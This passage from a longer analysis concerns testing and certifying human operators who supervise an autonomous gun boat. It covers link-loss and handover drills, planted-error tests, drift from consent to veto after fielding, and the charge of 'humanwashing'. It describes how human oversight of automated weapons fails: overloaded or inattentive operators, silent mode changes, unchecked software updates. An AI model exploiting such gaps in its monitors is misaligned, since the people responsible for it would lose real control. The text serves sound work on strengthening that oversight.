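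In a link-loss drill, testers cut the connection before the operator approves an attack, just after, and while the gun is firing. They should also try partial failures, such as a frozen picture with a working command link. It can also be dangerous when the link returns. If the network delays an approval by a minute, the gun should reject it, because the target may have turned away. The Department of Defense guidebook includes network failures and slow responses in its advice on deliberately making systems fail. Testers should check that the system shows a clear error message, recovers properly and loses its functions gradually.

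In another drill, testers could disable the gun, switch the boat from consent to veto without warning, and time how long the operator takes to notice. The tactical director in the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown would probably have failed a test like this. If several operators don't notice before the first simulated shot, the display needs to change.

Handing control from the machine back to a person can also go wrong. In a 2023 case study that the guidebook summarizes, experts used STPA to examine an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. The aircraft had passed the mandatory safety reviews but had not yet had its flight test. The experts found that some handover procedures were ambiguous and that the maneuver for returning control to a person might be unsafe. Altogether they found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures.

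A handover test should measure how long the operator takes to give the first correct command after receiving control. It could also show whether graceful degradation works as Cowen and Williams hope. Half the operators would see a warning that the software was having difficulty compensating for a problem, and the other half would learn of the problem only when the software stopped compensating. If the warning works, the operators who saw it should recover sooner.

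### Why exercises may overstate vigilance

The harbor boat's software wrongly labels about two harmless craft a year, so testers would have to wait almost 30 years for 59 real errors. They therefore have to present errors far more often than they occur in service. If one test request in 20 is wrong and each takes 40 seconds to judge, the operator faces an error about every 13 minutes. On ordinary duty, the operator would face one about every six months and have much less reason to expect it.

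People also know when they are in an exercise. An instructor may be watching, and the test ends before boredom becomes a serious problem, so the results can overstate vigilance. Stensrud and colleagues, writing about the Norwegian drone course, warn that missing emotional stress and unrealistic time pressure limit how well coordination learned in a simulator carries over to live operations. They add that operators may take a simulation less seriously because nothing is at stake, which could make an exercise understate vigilance. Overstatement is more likely for monitors who wait months for a rare error.

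Testers can hide a few errors in long, ordinary shifts without announcing the dates, so that operators are less likely to know when they are being tested. They can keep planting errors after the weapon enters service, provided that approving a planted target can't fire it. Cowen and Williams recommend regular practice with critical events to keep operators alert, so the planted errors would also serve as training. But testers would then be measuring how many errors operators catch when they expect some to be planted, and that share might fall if the unit stopped planting them.

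### Certifying the operators

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires the armed services to certify that operators have been trained in the weapon's capabilities and lawful use, and to review that training periodically. This is a sensible minimum, but a trained operator can still approve every target on the screen.

The Norwegian course goes further by including live flights, in which operators use the same interface as in the simulator. Stensrud and colleagues report that operators complied with the syllabus and guidelines in the two sessions they examined. This suggests that the operators were disciplined, but it doesn't show how many of the drones' mistakes they would catch.

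A more useful certificate would depend on how the operator performs in tests with planted errors. It would specify the role, the number of robots and the software version it covers, and it would expire. An operator certified to approve shots from one boat would need another test before monitoring three boats.

Kahn and colleagues also recommend qualification standards for users, and the need is clearest after an update. In December 2023, Tesla sent two million cars a software update meant to keep drivers attentive. Drivers could read a summary but received no training or certification. A navy has much more control over its operators than a carmaker has over its customers, so it has less excuse for letting them learn about a new mode while on duty.

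### How a role drifts after fielding

An operator's role can change without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose a navy tests its operators with one boat each, then gives each operator three to save staff. Every shot still requires consent, but each operator now receives three times as many requests. If the typical time spent on a request falls from 35 seconds to 12, the operators have probably stopped checking something.

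| Change | Warning sign | What should trigger a new analysis |
|---|---|---|
| More robots per person | Shorter checks, or more requests that expire unanswered | Any number above the one tested |
| Default changed from consent to veto | Actions in the log with no matching approval | Any change of default, even a temporary one |
| Thinner training | Newer operators catch fewer planted errors, or can't say what the robot does if they don't respond | A shorter course, or an operator on duty with an expired certificate |
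| Software update | A sudden change in the override rate or in how often the software uses each label | Any change to the classification, display or modes |

The most serious change is switching the default from operator consent to operator veto, which may begin as an emergency measure during an alert and then be left in place. Under Directive 3000.09, testers must look for new operating states after a software change. The Pentagon's operational testing office can order tests of each new state, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new test of the whole system. A switch from consent to veto should count as such a change, even if it takes only one line of code.

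The Department of Defense manual requires program managers to define which changes after fielding will trigger new tests. It also directs testers to support automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. A unit could go back to the old software until it had tested the new version. It could also learn from a shared record of near misses, such as the repository in the Senate's draft bill, about drift that other units had already noticed.

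Frequent updates make testing harder. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, point out that a company may finish the next version of a model before reviewers have finished testing the last one, and that even a small change in training data can significantly alter a model's behavior. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense companies so that review happens during development, though companies would decide how much to use the advisers.

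Such advisers might find problems earlier, but unlike a standard test after each update, they couldn't show whether operators catch the new version's mistakes. With 59 errors among 1,180 requests, the harbor test would take about 13 hours, or a little over two hours each for six operators. The testers would have to replace the cases regularly because operators would start to remember them.

### Answering the charge of humanwashing

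Wilson and colleagues accuse an organization of "humanwashing" when it mentions a human in the loop to reassure people without showing that the human makes any difference. They suggest asking what effect the person is supposed to have and whether any work demonstrates it. They also cite the researcher Ben Green's argument that requiring human oversight can legitimize flawed algorithms and help agencies avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause.

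Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of more than 100 studies in which people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, mainly in decision tasks. Where the AI was better than the people, adding a person tended to reduce performance. This result concerns overall performance, not wrongful attacks, so it can't settle whether supervision helps with a particular weapon. But it means that an armed force can't assume that adding a person helps.

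To rebut the charge, the armed force would have to compare the machine alone with the machine and its operator on the same cases. In the 200-craft exercise, the software alone would have attacked all 60 harmless craft. With the operator, it would have attacked six, but adding the operator also let seven attackers through. That is strong evidence that the operator made a difference.

The comparison should use ordinary operators, the current software and the workload operators will have in service. People who don't work for the manufacturer should choose the test errors and count the results. If the details are secret, an independent inspector could still confirm the catch rate, the false refusal rate and the share of interventions that came in time. If the catch rate were low, officials would have to stop describing the operator as a reliable safeguard, though the operator could still be useful.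 A good result would support claims only about the role tested. A test of one operator supervising one boat would be weak evidence of how well the same operator could supervise three.
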